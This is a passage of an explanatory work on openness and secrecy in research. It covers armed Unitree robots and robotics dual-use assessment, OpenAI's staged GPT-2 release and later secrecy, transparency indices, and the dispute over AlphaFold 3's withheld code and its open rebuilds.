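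Military Times (2022) doubted the pledge from the start because of the words "when possible". It also noted that another company, Ghost Robotics, had already exhibited a robot dog with a gun on its back. Buyers who want armed robots can go to companies that haven't signed the pledge.

Unitree had already struggled to control its products. In July 2022 a video showed one of its robots firing a weapon that a Russian hoverbike maker had reportedly fitted. After Russian media showed another Unitree robot with a rocket launcher, the company said its products were for civilian use only, blamed resellers and said it could not trace the robot, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese robotic dog maker Unitree distances itself from Russian report*.

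More armed Unitree robots appeared after the company signed. Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions and security risks, reports that US Marines tested one with a rocket launcher in November 2023. In April 2025 China's military released a video of a Unitree Go2 firing an automatic rifle. In June 2026 the Pentagon added Unitree to its list of companies it says support China's military, according to *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree* (Stan, 2026). *China's newest robotic wolf climbs rocks, and carries heavy loads* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that an armed version of a newer model appeared in joint military drills that summer.

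Unitree says it does not sell to China's military, and Kharon could not establish how the army got the robots. Universities are one possible route, as at least eight of Unitree's university customers hold licences for classified defence research or manufacturing. One of them, North University of China, is known for its weapons research. In documents from December 2022, two months after the pledge, it gave "weapon science and technology" as the purpose of its Unitree purchase. A careful review of customers should have caught this purchase.

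Unitree may have kept the narrowest part of its promise, since nobody has shown that the company itself armed a robot. Its promise to review customers has been much less effective, at least for a company that sells robots at such low prices. Its robot dogs start below $3,000, while Boston Dynamics charges about $75,000 for Spot, and a company that sells cheaper robots has many more buyers and resellers to track. China has also restricted what companies may publish about its military since March 2025, so Unitree might not be free to disclose military use of its robots even if it knew of any.

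Technology has also moved from the military to civilian companies. Martina (2026) reports in *How US military funding propelled China’s robot dogs* that Unitree based its most successful robot dogs on innovations the US military had helped fund.

### Assessing a robot tool before release

Righetti and Boulanin think roboticists should consider misuse before they publish. Nuclear and biological researchers work under strict rules about what they may study, where they may study it and sometimes what they may publish. bioRxiv and medRxiv, the preprint servers for biology and medicine, screen submissions for biosecurity and health risks. Roboticists have no comparable screening and little guidance. Most universities do not teach them about dual-use risks, and nobody rewards them for assessing those risks before they upload software.

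Righetti and Boulanin consider this gap serious because robot weapons are much easier to make than nuclear or biological ones. A motivated individual can build them from open designs and ordinary commercial parts. However, a small armed drone can kill people but cannot spread between them like a pathogen. Robotics may therefore need guidance on frequent, moderate harms more than the strict controls that biologists use to prevent rare catastrophes.

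They suggest a matrix for evaluating a release. An assessor rates the likelihood of misuse and the severity of the consequences, each from 1 (low) to 3 (high), and multiplies the two numbers. The likelihood depends on how mature the tool is, how widely its developers distribute it and how much skill adapting it takes. The assessor then decides whether to accept the risk, reduce it, avoid it by withholding the work, or pass the problem on by alerting a government or the wider field.

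Righetti and Boulanin do not score any particular tool, but they compare drone flight software with an open source surgical robot. Someone could hurt people with either, but the flight software is easier to misuse, and a moving drone can do damage on a larger scale. An assessor might give the flight software 3 for likelihood and 2 for severity, for a score of 6. A surgical robot with 1 for likelihood and 2 for severity would score 2, low enough to release with basic precautions or none. The score of 6 is harder to act on because the grid marks it as high risk, but the key lists it under both medium risk, which calls for precautions, and high risk, which calls for drastic action or avoidance. That ambiguity could determine whether developers publish a tool like ArduPilot.

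An assessment at first release can also miss risks that develop later. In 2009 ArduPilot was an immature hobby project, and an assessor would probably have given it a low score. Its potential for misuse grew as volunteers made it more reliable and easier to use, which also made it useful to rescue teams. Developers could repeat the assessment before each major version, but by the time one received a worrying score, thousands of people would already have the previous version.

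The matrix also leaves out benefits, which Righetti and Boulanin say assessors must weigh separately. They accept that this weighing is subjective and recommend including people with different views. For example, one assessor might record Ukraine's use of open drone software as a harm and another might record it as a benefit.

They make four proposals:

- Universities should offer courses on responsible research, and also teach dual-use risks and security within ordinary robotics courses.
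- Funders, journals and professional bodies should encourage risk assessments, for example by requiring them for some grants or giving awards for good ones.
- The field should moderate high-risk material. It could screen papers, and require people to identify themselves and state their purpose before they download certain code, as gene synthesis companies already do with customers.
- Roboticists should agree on red lines and write them into terms of use, which would give them grounds to refuse updates to people who cross those lines, or to sue them.

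The first two would take relatively little effort and might lead some researchers to leave out a dangerous detail, but they would not stop anyone who already had the software. Identity checks would do more, but they would turn open release into structured access, and an approved user could still pass the code on. Such checks would work best for a new tool that few people had copied. The red lines would face the same lack of agreement that Lin and Moon found among open source developers. Righetti and Boulanin also want a professional body to record actual cases of misuse, which would be especially useful because the present evidence is mostly scattered reports from wars.

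None of this is a case for closing robotics research. Righetti and Boulanin write that closing it unilaterally or indiscriminately would be "a very damaging response", and in a shorter version for IEEE Spectrum they say that losing open resources such as ROS would be devastating to the field. Brock compares restricting open source after the drone strike to banning knives after a stabbing. She overlooks that software, unlike a knife, costs nothing to copy and improves with each version, but she is right that restrictions would mostly hurt peaceful users. In 2014, for example, searchers used an ArduPilot plane to find a missing light aircraft in Florida. If the project closed, rescue teams, farmers and students would lose their updates, while armies with their own programmers could keep developing their copies.

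## GPT-2 and the turn from publication to secrecy at AI companies

Ten years after the first version of ArduPilot went online, OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, kept most of its text generator GPT-2 private while it investigated how people might misuse it.

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It had trained the model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, to predict the next word in the text of 8 million web pages. Given an opening sentence, GPT-2 could continue for a page in readable English. OpenAI estimated that about half of its attempts were reasonable on widely discussed subjects, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus. It did worse on technical subjects and sometimes described fires burning under water.

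OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the harms the laboratory feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abuse and fake posts on social media, and cheaper spam and phishing. OpenAI published a paper and a version of GPT-2 with 8 percent of the full model's parameters, but withheld the full model, the training code and the data. In May it switched to a staged release and began sharing the larger versions privately with outside researchers.

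| Date in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI released with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes, for research on detecting them |
| August | 774 million | A standard legal agreement for sharing models between organisations |
| November | 1.5 billion | A detector and a document describing the model's known biases |

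Synced (2019) reported the final stage on 5 November, almost nine months after the announcement.

### The objections of 2019

Many academics who worked on language disliked the decision. A day after the announcement, Howard (2019) reported two of their complaints in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*: the model was nothing special, and OpenAI was keeping it back to generate media hype. François Chollet, who created the widely used deep learning library Keras, called the decision a publicity stunt, according to VentureBeat. OpenAI did get a great deal of publicity, but it also spent the next nine months arranging studies with four universities and building a detector, which a laboratory that wanted only headlines had little reason to do.

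The complaint that GPT-2 was nothing special was weaker. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* cited a test in which a model predicts the last word of a passage. Researchers score it by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model has left to choose from. People score between 1 and 2, the previous best model scored 99, and GPT-2 scored 8.6.

Hugh Zhang, a researcher at Stanford, accepted that misuse was a fair worry but thought secrecy was the wrong remedy. In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, published in The Gradient, he distinguished destructive technologies, such as engineered viruses, from deceptive ones, such as Photoshop. Knowing about a virus does not protect anyone from it, so society has to restrict access. A faked photograph loses most of its power once people know that anyone can fake one, and Zhang expected the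 same of faked text. He also feared that other laboratories would copy OpenAI's secrecy and that researchers would lose the ability to check extraordinary claims. He thought that if OpenAI wanted a delay, it should commit to a release date.

Zhang's comparison works for a reader who meets one suspicious article. It does not address volume, which was much of what OpenAI feared, because a sceptical public still has to sort through the spam. Zhang also argued that GPT-2's unselected samples were much less coherent than the ones OpenAI featured, but he had linked to the wrong samples and had to add a correction. The right ones were much closer to the featured samples.

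Anima Anandkumar, then director of machine learning research at Nvidia, told VentureBeat that withholding the model would hurt students and poorly funded academics most and would do little to stop malicious people from reproducing it from the paper. The OpenAI researchers Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage replied that they were being cautious because they were not highly confident that people would put the model to more good uses than bad ones.

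### Rebuilding GPT-2 for $50,000

OpenAI did not expect to keep GPT-2 secret for long. In February it acknowledged that other groups could reproduce the model, and it hoped only to limit who did so at first and give the field time for discussion. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced it. Most kept their largest models private, and some, including Hugging Face, adopted staged release.

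Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, worked with colleagues to build their own version of the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 model that OpenAI had withheld. In *OpenGPT-2*, they report that they had no previous experience of language modelling. They started from the published code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). OpenAI had not released its training text, so they collected their own by following links that Reddit users had voted up, as OpenAI had done. Google supplied the cloud computing for training, worth about $50,000 at list prices. Their model scored about as well as GPT-2 on most of the text they tested. They released it in August, arguing that so many people could do the same that withholding the model achieved little, and that such models were the best available tools for detecting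 machine-written text.

Rebuilding GPT-2 was somewhat harder than this suggests. Connor Leahy, a student who later co-founded EleutherAI, also tried. In *Addendum*, Leahy (2019) admitted that he had lacked some details of OpenAI's method, had made beginner's mistakes in testing, and had a weaker model than he first thought. He decided not to release it. Missing details can therefore slow people down, though falling computing prices undo much of the benefit of withholding them. 3DTested's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672* describes how Andrej Karpathy did this in 2024 on a single rented machine.

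### What the tests found

OpenAI's partners at Cornell University showed people news stories written by GPT-2. In one group, 72 percent found them credible, compared with 83 percent for real New York Times articles. A person had chosen the better samples, as a propagandist would, so the result reflects human selection as well as the model's writing.

In a later Cornell survey, readers gave the 355-million-parameter version a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI treated the small difference between the last two scores as a reason to release the full model. This was a judgment about added risk, since anyone who wanted to write fake news in October could already download a model that was nearly as convincing.

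Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, among them white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's detector caught about 95 percent of the full model's output, but the company had estimated in August that a useful detector would need to be at least 99.9 percent accurate. The gap matters because people still write most of the text online. On a site with a million human posts a day, a detector that wrongly flagged one in twenty would flag 50,000 of them daily.

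OpenAI wrote in November that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code for doing so and no actual cases. It added that it could not know of every threat.

Both sides have cited this outcome, but it is weak evidence for either. Anyone who thinks the delay prevented harm has to explain why the Brown students' version, public from August, caused no visible harm either. Critics cannot conclude that the fear was foolish, because OpenAI looked for misuse for only a few months and GPT-2 wrote too unreliably to be of much use to people who produce disinformation professionally. OpenAI itself expected misuse to become more likely as models improved. The episode is more informative about timing. The method was public and a copy cost $50,000, so withholding the weights delayed public access to such a model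 by about six months. That was long enough to run some useful studies, but it also delayed researchers who could not afford their own copy.

### OpenAI's founding promise and its private exceptions

When OpenAI launched in December 2015, it said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. These commitments fit Merton's norm that scientists should share their findings. In private, the founders had already discussed limits. That October, Sam Altman had suggested to Elon Musk that the two of them start a safety board, which would hold a "second key" for releases.

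In an email thread from January 2016, published by Internal Tech Emails, OpenAI's research director, Ilya Sutskever, discussed an essay questioning whether AI should be open. Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, had pointed to the essay and asked for counter-arguments. Sutskever summarized its concern that if AI could suddenly improve itself far beyond human ability, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough computers to build the unsafe kind. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from the results, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk answered "Yup", according to OpenAI (2024), which published the exchange after he sued the company.

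OpenAI's commentary on the email left out a parenthetical remark that VentureBeat printed in full. In it, Sutskever wrote that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". OpenAI could not pay as much as Google, and many scientists wanted to publish. So within a month of the launch, its research director already had a safety argument for becoming secretive later, and his reason for sharing research in the meantime was self-interested. OpenAI therefore did not simply start as an idealistic laboratory and later turn commercial.

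Money still changed the balance between publication and secrecy. OpenAI says it realised in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars a year for computing. Yet its 2018 charter gave only "safety and security concerns" as reasons for publishing less in future. In March 2019, between the first and second stages of GPT-2's release, OpenAI set up a profit-making arm, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that summer.

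In 2020, OpenAI offered its next model, GPT-3, only through a paid API. According to an essay in Reboot, the company cited safety concerns and made a lucrative decision. OpenAI was franker about the money in its own announcement. The first reason it gave was that selling access would pay for research, followed by the difficulty of running such a large model and the ease of cutting off abusers. OpenAI kept the weights private but still published much of the science in the GPT-3 paper, including the model's size, its design and the main sources of its training text.

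OpenAI's leaders also saw open release as a way to limit competition. On 1 October 2022 Altman emailed OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run at home, before Stability AI or someone else did. He wrote that this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded" (email reproduced from the court record in Willison, 2026). Heath (2026), in *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, found texts from the same year in which Sutskever worried that OpenAI was not going far enough with open source "to really hurt stability". Mira Murati, another executive, also saw a chance to reduce competition, but she wanted to reach developers and objected to rushing out a model just because a rival was about to release one.

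Supporters of open release predict that it will bring in new competitors. Altman expected a well-timed release by the leading company to keep them out. Both effects are possible, depending on who releases what. OpenAI did not carry out the plan. It released its next open-weight language models, gpt-oss, in 2025, some months after Altman told users that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness (quoted by uzyn in *OpenAI on Open AI Strategy*). He added that not all his colleagues agreed. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Musk's lawsuit, which accused OpenAI of abandoning its non-profit mission, ended in May 2026 with a jury verdict for the company.

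### The GPT-4 report and the problem of mixed motives

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* of March 2023 runs to about a hundred pages, mostly on test results and risks, but does not give the model's size, design, hardware, training data or training method. OpenAI attributed the omissions to "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Its charter had not mentioned competition as a reason for publishing less. Sutskever told The Verge that month that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", though he expected that to change.

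Such candour is rare, and without it outsiders have little evidence of why a company keeps its research secret. Suppose a company finds a much cheaper way to train a model. Publishing the method would help a rival undercut the company and help a hostile government build a version without safeguards. A company that cared only about profit and one that cared only about safety would therefore both keep the method secret, and both would give safety as the reason.

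A spammer would have no use for the number of parameters in GPT-4, but a competitor could use it to estimate how much to spend, so OpenAI's decision to withhold it looks commercial. OpenAI's defenders can reply that anything that helps rivals also speeds up the race between laboratories. That may be true, but the same argument would justify withholding any detail, so no particular omission could count as evidence against it.

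Companies hold the evidence that could separate safety motives from competitive ones, such as internal risk assessments and emails between executives. The public saw OpenAI's emails because two of its founders fell out and went to court, and even then lawyers on each side chose what to emphasise. Independent reviewers could judge the motives better if companies showed them what they kept from rivals. In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI promised further details to third parties who could advise on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of transparency.

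### Measuring what companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much AI companies disclose, regardless of their motives. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score each company on 100 yes-or-no questions about its main model, giving a point for each item the company makes public. The questions cover what went into the model, such as the data, the workers who labelled it and the computing power; the model's abilities and risks; and what happens after release, such as how many people use it and how the company handles violations. A high score does not mean that a model is safe or that anyone can download it.

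| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | Meta (Llama 2), 54 | Amazon (Titan Text), 12 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | BigCode (StarCoder), 85 | Adept (Fuyu-8B), 33 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 | IBM (Granite 3.3), 95 | xAI (Grok 3) and Midjourney (V7), 14 |

Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* expressed the hope that a public ranking would push companies to disclose more. For a while it seemed to, though part of the improvement in 2024 came from the researchers asking companies to report on themselves. In response, each company disclosed previously unpublished information on about 17 indicators on average.

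The fall in scores in 2025 may partly reflect changes to the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers added new questions and made several old ones stricter, so a company could lose points without hiding anything new. The set of companies had also changed. But the stricter test cannot explain the whole fall, because IBM scored 95 on it. OpenAI fell from 49 to 35 and Meta from 60 to 31. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, found that companies were most secretive about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models after release.

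Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) records that seven companies wrote their own reports for that edition. Six did not, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, two of the best-known developers of open-weight models. Alibaba scored 26 and DeepSeek 32, both below OpenAI.

Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) found that 13 developers had made uneven progress in publishing the effects of their models, and warned that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour private disclosure. AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026) describes a review of more than 150 documents that looked at practices such as sharing usage information and reporting incidents. Regulators may be able to act on a confidential report, but university researchers cannot test it or build on it.

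### Google DeepMind's publication rules

Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind GPT-2 and nearly every later language model, and published it in 2017, so OpenAI could use it without asking. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had become much more reluctant to publish work of this kind. The newspaper spoke to seven current and former researchers, who described a stricter review process and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. One said they could not imagine the company releasing the transformer papers now.

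An embargo of six months is mild by commercial standards, and Google DeepMind still publishes a great deal. Researchers also told the newspaper that the company had blocked a paper showing that its Gemini model compared badly with rivals. This is more troubling for science, because if laboratories publish their good results and hold back the bad ones, the literature becomes misleading as well as incomplete, and readers cannot correct for papers they don't know about. These accounts came from unnamed employees, and Google DeepMind did not accept that it had turned away from open research.

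Tighter publication rules also affect researchers' careers. A company can offer salary and shares in place of credit for publishing first, but a researcher who has published nothing for three years will find it harder to return to a university. Sutskever's remark about recruitment suggests that OpenAI once had to offer openness to attract researchers.

### Sharing in academic machine learning

University researchers in machine learning usually post a paper online as a preprint before peer review, so a new method can spread within days. Researchers shared code less consistently than Ré (2023) suggests in *AI's Linux Moment*, which describes a strong open source tradition since the start of the deep learning era. When Gundersen and Kjensmo examined 400 papers from two leading AI conferences in 2018, only 6 percent came with the code for the method.

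Conferences then began to press authors to share their code. NeurIPS, one of the largest, introduced a code policy and a reproducibility checklist in 2019. About three-quarters of its accepted papers provided code that year, up from about half the year before. Authors now have to state whether they provide code and data, how they chose their settings and how much computing power they used. NeurIPS rejects papers without the checklist, but authors may answer "no" to the question about code if they give a reason. A stricter rule would have kept out many company papers, which academics wanted to read.

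Companies can also avoid peer review by not submitting to conferences. OpenAI posted the GPT-4 report as a preprint, so no referee could require it to include the missing details. The report looked like a scientific paper and scientists cited it as one, but it left out too much for anyone to repeat the work.

### What a fully open model allows

A researcher at Ai2, the non-profit institute that makes the fully open Olmo models, wrote in Interconnects that the institute wants to help academics and regulators keep up with the companies commercialising AI.

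OLMoTrace, a tool Ai2 released in 2025, searches trillions of words of training text within seconds for word-for-word matches to a passage Olmo has written. A match doesn't prove that a document caused the answer, but it gives researchers a document to examine. Access to the training text also helps them check for a common problem in testing, where a model does well on an exam because the questions were in its training text. Someone who has only the weights can only guess at this from the model's behaviour.

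The hundreds of copies that Ai2 saved during training allow a different kind of experiment. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) tested the usual assumption that more training is better. The team fine-tuned copies of a small Olmo model, saved at different points in its training, to follow instructions. After this fine-tuning, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2 percent worse on several standard tests than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. The team could not have found this decline with only the finished model.

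Researchers can also change one part of the training and repeat it, for instance removing a source of text to see which abilities get worse. This is the nearest thing the field has to a controlled experiment, but it is expensive. Few universities can afford to retrain a large model, even with the full recipe, so they work with small ones. Ai2 depends on donors and sponsors, much as ROS did. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million to its open models, which is a large sum for academic research but small compared with the leading companies' budgets. The most capable models therefore remain closed, and researchers who discover something in Olmo often cannot check whether it also holds for those models.

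## AlphaFold, journal sharing rules and commercial secrecy

Google DeepMind's caution about publishing extends to its biology research, which includes AlphaFold, a series of models that predict the shapes of proteins. The company released AlphaFold 2 openly in 2021. In 2024 it published AlphaFold 3 without the code, and more than a thousand scientists signed a letter of protest.

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Most drugs work by attaching to a protein, often in a pocket on its surface, and blocking or changing its activity. A chemist who knows the shape of the pocket can look for molecules that fit it. Measuring a protein's shape in the laboratory, for instance by growing crystals of the protein and firing X-rays at them, can take months or years, and no method works for some proteins. AlphaFold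 predicts the position of each atom from the order of the amino acids, which biologists can easily read from a gene.

### Two releases from one company

DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's code and weights online when its paper appeared in Nature in July 2021. With the European Bioinformatics Institute, it built a free database where biologists can look up a protein without running any software. The database holds over 214 million predicted structures, according to *A structural and functional bioinformatics study of QTY-designed retinylidene proteins*. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for protein structure prediction.

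DeepMind had built AlphaFold 2 for single proteins, but other researchers found almost immediately that a small change to the input let them predict how two proteins fit together. Some announced this on Twitter. DeepMind later trained a version specifically for this task, so it also benefited from work that outsiders had helped to start.

AlphaFold 3, released on 8 May 2024, predicts the structures of proteins together with DNA, RNA, metal ions and small molecules such as drugs. The user supplies the protein's sequence and the drug's chemical formula. The network estimates how each part relates to every other part, then starts with the atoms in random positions and moves them step by step into a plausible arrangement. In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) tested it on PoseBusters, a set of 428 proteins with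 small molecules attached. They counted a prediction as correct if the small molecule's atoms were on average within 2 ångströms of their true positions, slightly more than the length of a typical chemical bond. AlphaFold 3 easily beat standard docking programs, even though only those programs received the protein's measured structure.

All the scientific data used to train AlphaFold 3 came from public sources, chiefly the Protein Data Bank, where biologists have deposited measured structures for decades. DeepMind therefore had no private data to protect, but it did have a method and a trained model, which its sister company, Isomorphic Labs, was using to look for drugs. Isomorphic staff also helped write the paper.

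Scientists could use AlphaFold 3 only through a website, which was limited to non-commercial work and at first allowed each user ten predictions a day. The site also restricted which small molecules they could enter, so a chemist could not test a new drug candidate there.

### The argument over Nature's rules

Nature's policy, as quoted in Undark, requires authors to make "materials, data, code, and associated protocols promptly available". The AlphaFold 3 paper came with pseudocode instead of code. Pseudocode describes algorithms step by step, but a computer cannot run it.

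Stephanie Wankowicz, a computational biologist at the University of California, San Francisco, recalled in GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst* that emails were "flying" between researchers within an hour of publication. She and nine others wrote an open letter to the journal. Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues, in *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, made three main complaints:

- One of them, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the paper for Nature and had repeatedly asked for the code without getting it.
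- Because of the limits on the website, nobody could check the claims at scale, or test the predictions for new drug-like molecules at all.
- Turning the pseudocode into a working program would take months, and even then its authors might be unable to confirm that it matched the original.

The letter's signatories accepted that companies may profit from their inventions, but objected to companies using a journal's prestige to do so. They considered the paper's level of disclosure suitable for "an announcement on a company website".

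Nature's editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, defended the decision in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). She said the journal accepts that authors sometimes cannot share code openly, and that it considers factors such as biosecurity before making an exception. In such cases it asks for an alternative, such as pseudocode.

Commercial interests explain the limits on AlphaFold3 better than biosecurity does. DeepMind had said that the website struck the right balance between access for researchers and its commercial interests, according to a Nature news story quoted in Human Progress' *AI Protein Prediction Tool AlphaFold3 Is Now More Open*. The site also blocked the use from which Isomorphic hoped to make money. DeepMind was more direct about its reasons than OpenAI was with GPT-4, when outsiders had to guess how much weight OpenAI gave to safety and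 how much to competition.

Some readers of Retraction Watch took the company's side. One calculated that a dozen students with accounts could run about 7,000 predictions a month for free. That answers the complaint about volume, but extra accounts did not help anyone whose molecule was not on the list. Another preferred that companies publish with restrictions rather than keep their advances secret. This is a more serious argument, and Isomorphic would test it in 2026.

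After more than 500 people signed the letter, DeepMind and Isomorphic promised to release the model, including its weights, for academic use within six months. They posted the code on 11 November 2024. Goddard (2024), in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*, told a mailing list that applicants for the weights had to fill in a form and wait two or three days for approval. Only academics could apply. Nature then published an *Addendum* that directed readers to the code for running the model but did not mention any code for training it.

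This release was structured access, not "open source" as news reports called it, because the licence forbids commercial use. Two years later the terms still applied. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026) compared AlphaFold 3's results on different kinds of chip, which nobody could have done through the website. The paper's own code was published under the permissive MIT licence, but the model's predictions had to go in a separate archive for non-commercial use, and readers had to be sent to Google DeepMind for the weights.

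### How quickly others rebuilt it

The open letter's estimate of "months" was about right. Chai Discovery, a start-up, released its own version of the design in September 2024, with downloads initially limited to non-commercial use. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed in November with Boltz-1, which any company could use. In *Introducing Boltz-1*, the MIT Jameel Clinic promised the training code and data as well as the weights.

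| Model | Developer | First release | Months after AlphaFold 3 paper | Licence | Accuracy compared with AlphaFold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chai-1 | Chai Discovery | September 2024 | 4 | Non-commercial at first, later Apache | Close in its developer's tests |
| Boltz-1 | MIT | November 2024 | 6 | MIT | Somewhat lower |
| Protenix | ByteDance | January 2025 | 8 | Apache | Higher since version 2 (April 2026) |
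| OpenFold3 | OpenFold Consortium | October 2025 (preview) | 18 | Apache | Close on most tasks |
| OpenDDE | OpenDDE team | July 2026 (preview) | 26 | Apache | Higher |

Early claims that open models matched AlphaFold 3 were too generous. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) found that AlphaFold 3 still predicted structures better than Boltz, although Boltz-2 could also estimate how strongly a drug binds, which AlphaFold 3 cannot do. Tamarind Bio, a company that hosts such models, has complained that independent tests did not confirm many developers' scores, so it was sceptical when three teams announced within weeks in 2026 that they had overtaken AlphaFold 3. Its report, *The Open Models that Outperform AlphaFold3*, says the company confirmed the results for OpenDDE, Protenix-v2 and ESMFold2 by running the models on FoldBench, a shared set of test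 structures.

OpenFold3 took the longest of the direct copies, partly because its builders wanted others to be able to repeat every step. Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* describes technical settings that nobody had specified, and reports that some differences from AlphaFold 3 remain despite the team's efforts. NVIDIA dates the preview to 28 October 2025. OpenFold then described it as the only open model to match AlphaFold 3 on single RNA molecules, and said it did not yet do so on other tasks. In March 2026 the OpenFold Consortium released an improved version with its training data, and said the main remaining weakness was in predicting how antibodies bind to their targets.

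How long DeepMind's advantage lasted therefore depended on the user. Academics waited six months for code they could run. A drug company that wanted a free model of roughly similar quality waited about as long, until Boltz-1. A company that needed AlphaFold 3's full accuracy waited almost two years, until Protenix-v2 in April 2026. Isomorphic's lead was longer in each case because it had the model before the paper came out.

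Withholding the code accounts for only part of this. If DeepMind had published it in May 2024 on the same non-commercial terms, drug companies would still have needed an independent version, but its builders could have compared their work with the original from the start and would probably have finished sooner. Some of the two-year lead in accuracy came from the cost and difficulty of training such a model, which releasing the code would not have removed.

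Because of the delay, several teams spent time and computing power repeating a result that already existed. But biologists ended up with a choice of models on more generous terms than DeepMind's. Drug companies helped pay for one of these, the OpenFold Consortium's model, and NVIDIA lists Bayer, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Novo Nordisk among the consortium's members. They had the same reason as the companies that support ROS, since they compete on drugs but all gain from a shared tool for finding them.

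### Isomorphic's drug design engine

On 10 February 2026 Isomorphic Labs announced a more capable system, the Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine (IsoDDE), but did not publish a journal paper, release the code or provide a website for outside users. The company posted a 27-page report of test results on its own site, as the open letter had recommended for announcements of this kind.

Isomorphic Labs reported that its system, IsoDDE, was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest cases in Runs N' Poses, a test that includes drugs and proteins unlike those in the training data. IsoDDE is also better at estimating how strongly a drug will bind than Boltz-2 and the slow physics calculations chemists normally use. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a Columbia University biologist who works on open versions of AlphaFold, compared the advance to an "AlphaFold4" in the Scientific American article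 *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*. He added that "we know nothing of the details".

Isomorphic's president, Max Jaderberg, said that its models were "profoundly different" from other people's and that the company had no plans to explain how. He hoped the report would "galvanize" other teams, although they could not tell from it what to copy. Diego del Alamo of Takeda Pharmaceuticals pointed out that Isomorphic had been seeking access to drug companies' private structures, which might account for some of the improvement. Gabriele Corso, a developer of Boltz-2, doubted that private data were essential, because his team was still making gains with public data.

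In *Introducing IsoDDE, ready or not*, the researcher amorehead objected that third parties could not verify any of the results, and expected other companies to become bolder about withholding their models. The AlphaFold 3 paper annoyed scientists but described the method in detail, and they had working copies within months. The IsoDDE report gave them very little to build from. This difference bears on the reader's argument for tolerating restricted papers, because a journal that insists on full code may lose a paper like AlphaFold 3's, along with its pseudocode.

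Open developers caught up on structure prediction anyway, in less than five months. The OpenDDE team released a preview of its model on 3 July 2026, according to *OpenDDE-Preview* (2026). *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (2026) reports that the model predicts structures as accurately as IsoDDE. Most copies of AlphaFold 3 took longer, even though DeepMind had disclosed much more than Isomorphic. The most likely reason is that the OpenDDE team built on Protenix and OpenFold3, whose developers had already worked out and published the details DeepMind had left out. Isomorphic's report also helped by showing rivals that such accuracy was possible, an effect Paul David described.

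OpenDDE has not replaced everything in IsoDDE. OpenDDE's developers describe predicting binding strength and designing new molecules as capabilities to build on top of it, and they advise against using the preview in production. Isomorphic has other versions of its engine that draw on different data, including some for work with partners, so the published scores may not reflect the engine's best performance.

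A rival that matched Isomorphic's model would also still have to match its business. Isomorphic has candidate drugs of its own and agreements with Eli Lilly, Novartis and Johnson & Johnson that could be worth billions of pounds. In May 2026 it raised $2.1 billion to develop the engine and expand its list of drug candidates (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). Patents can protect a successful drug even after everyone has an equally good model, which somewhat weakens the commercial case for secrecy. However, a company that finds a promising molecule six months before its rivals can also patent it first. Johnson & Johnson has hedged by both partnering with Isomorphic and joining the OpenFold Consortium.

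### How often academics refuse

The scientists who protested about AlphaFold 3 appealed to the norm of sharing that Merton described, but surveys of scientists show that many academics do not fully follow it.

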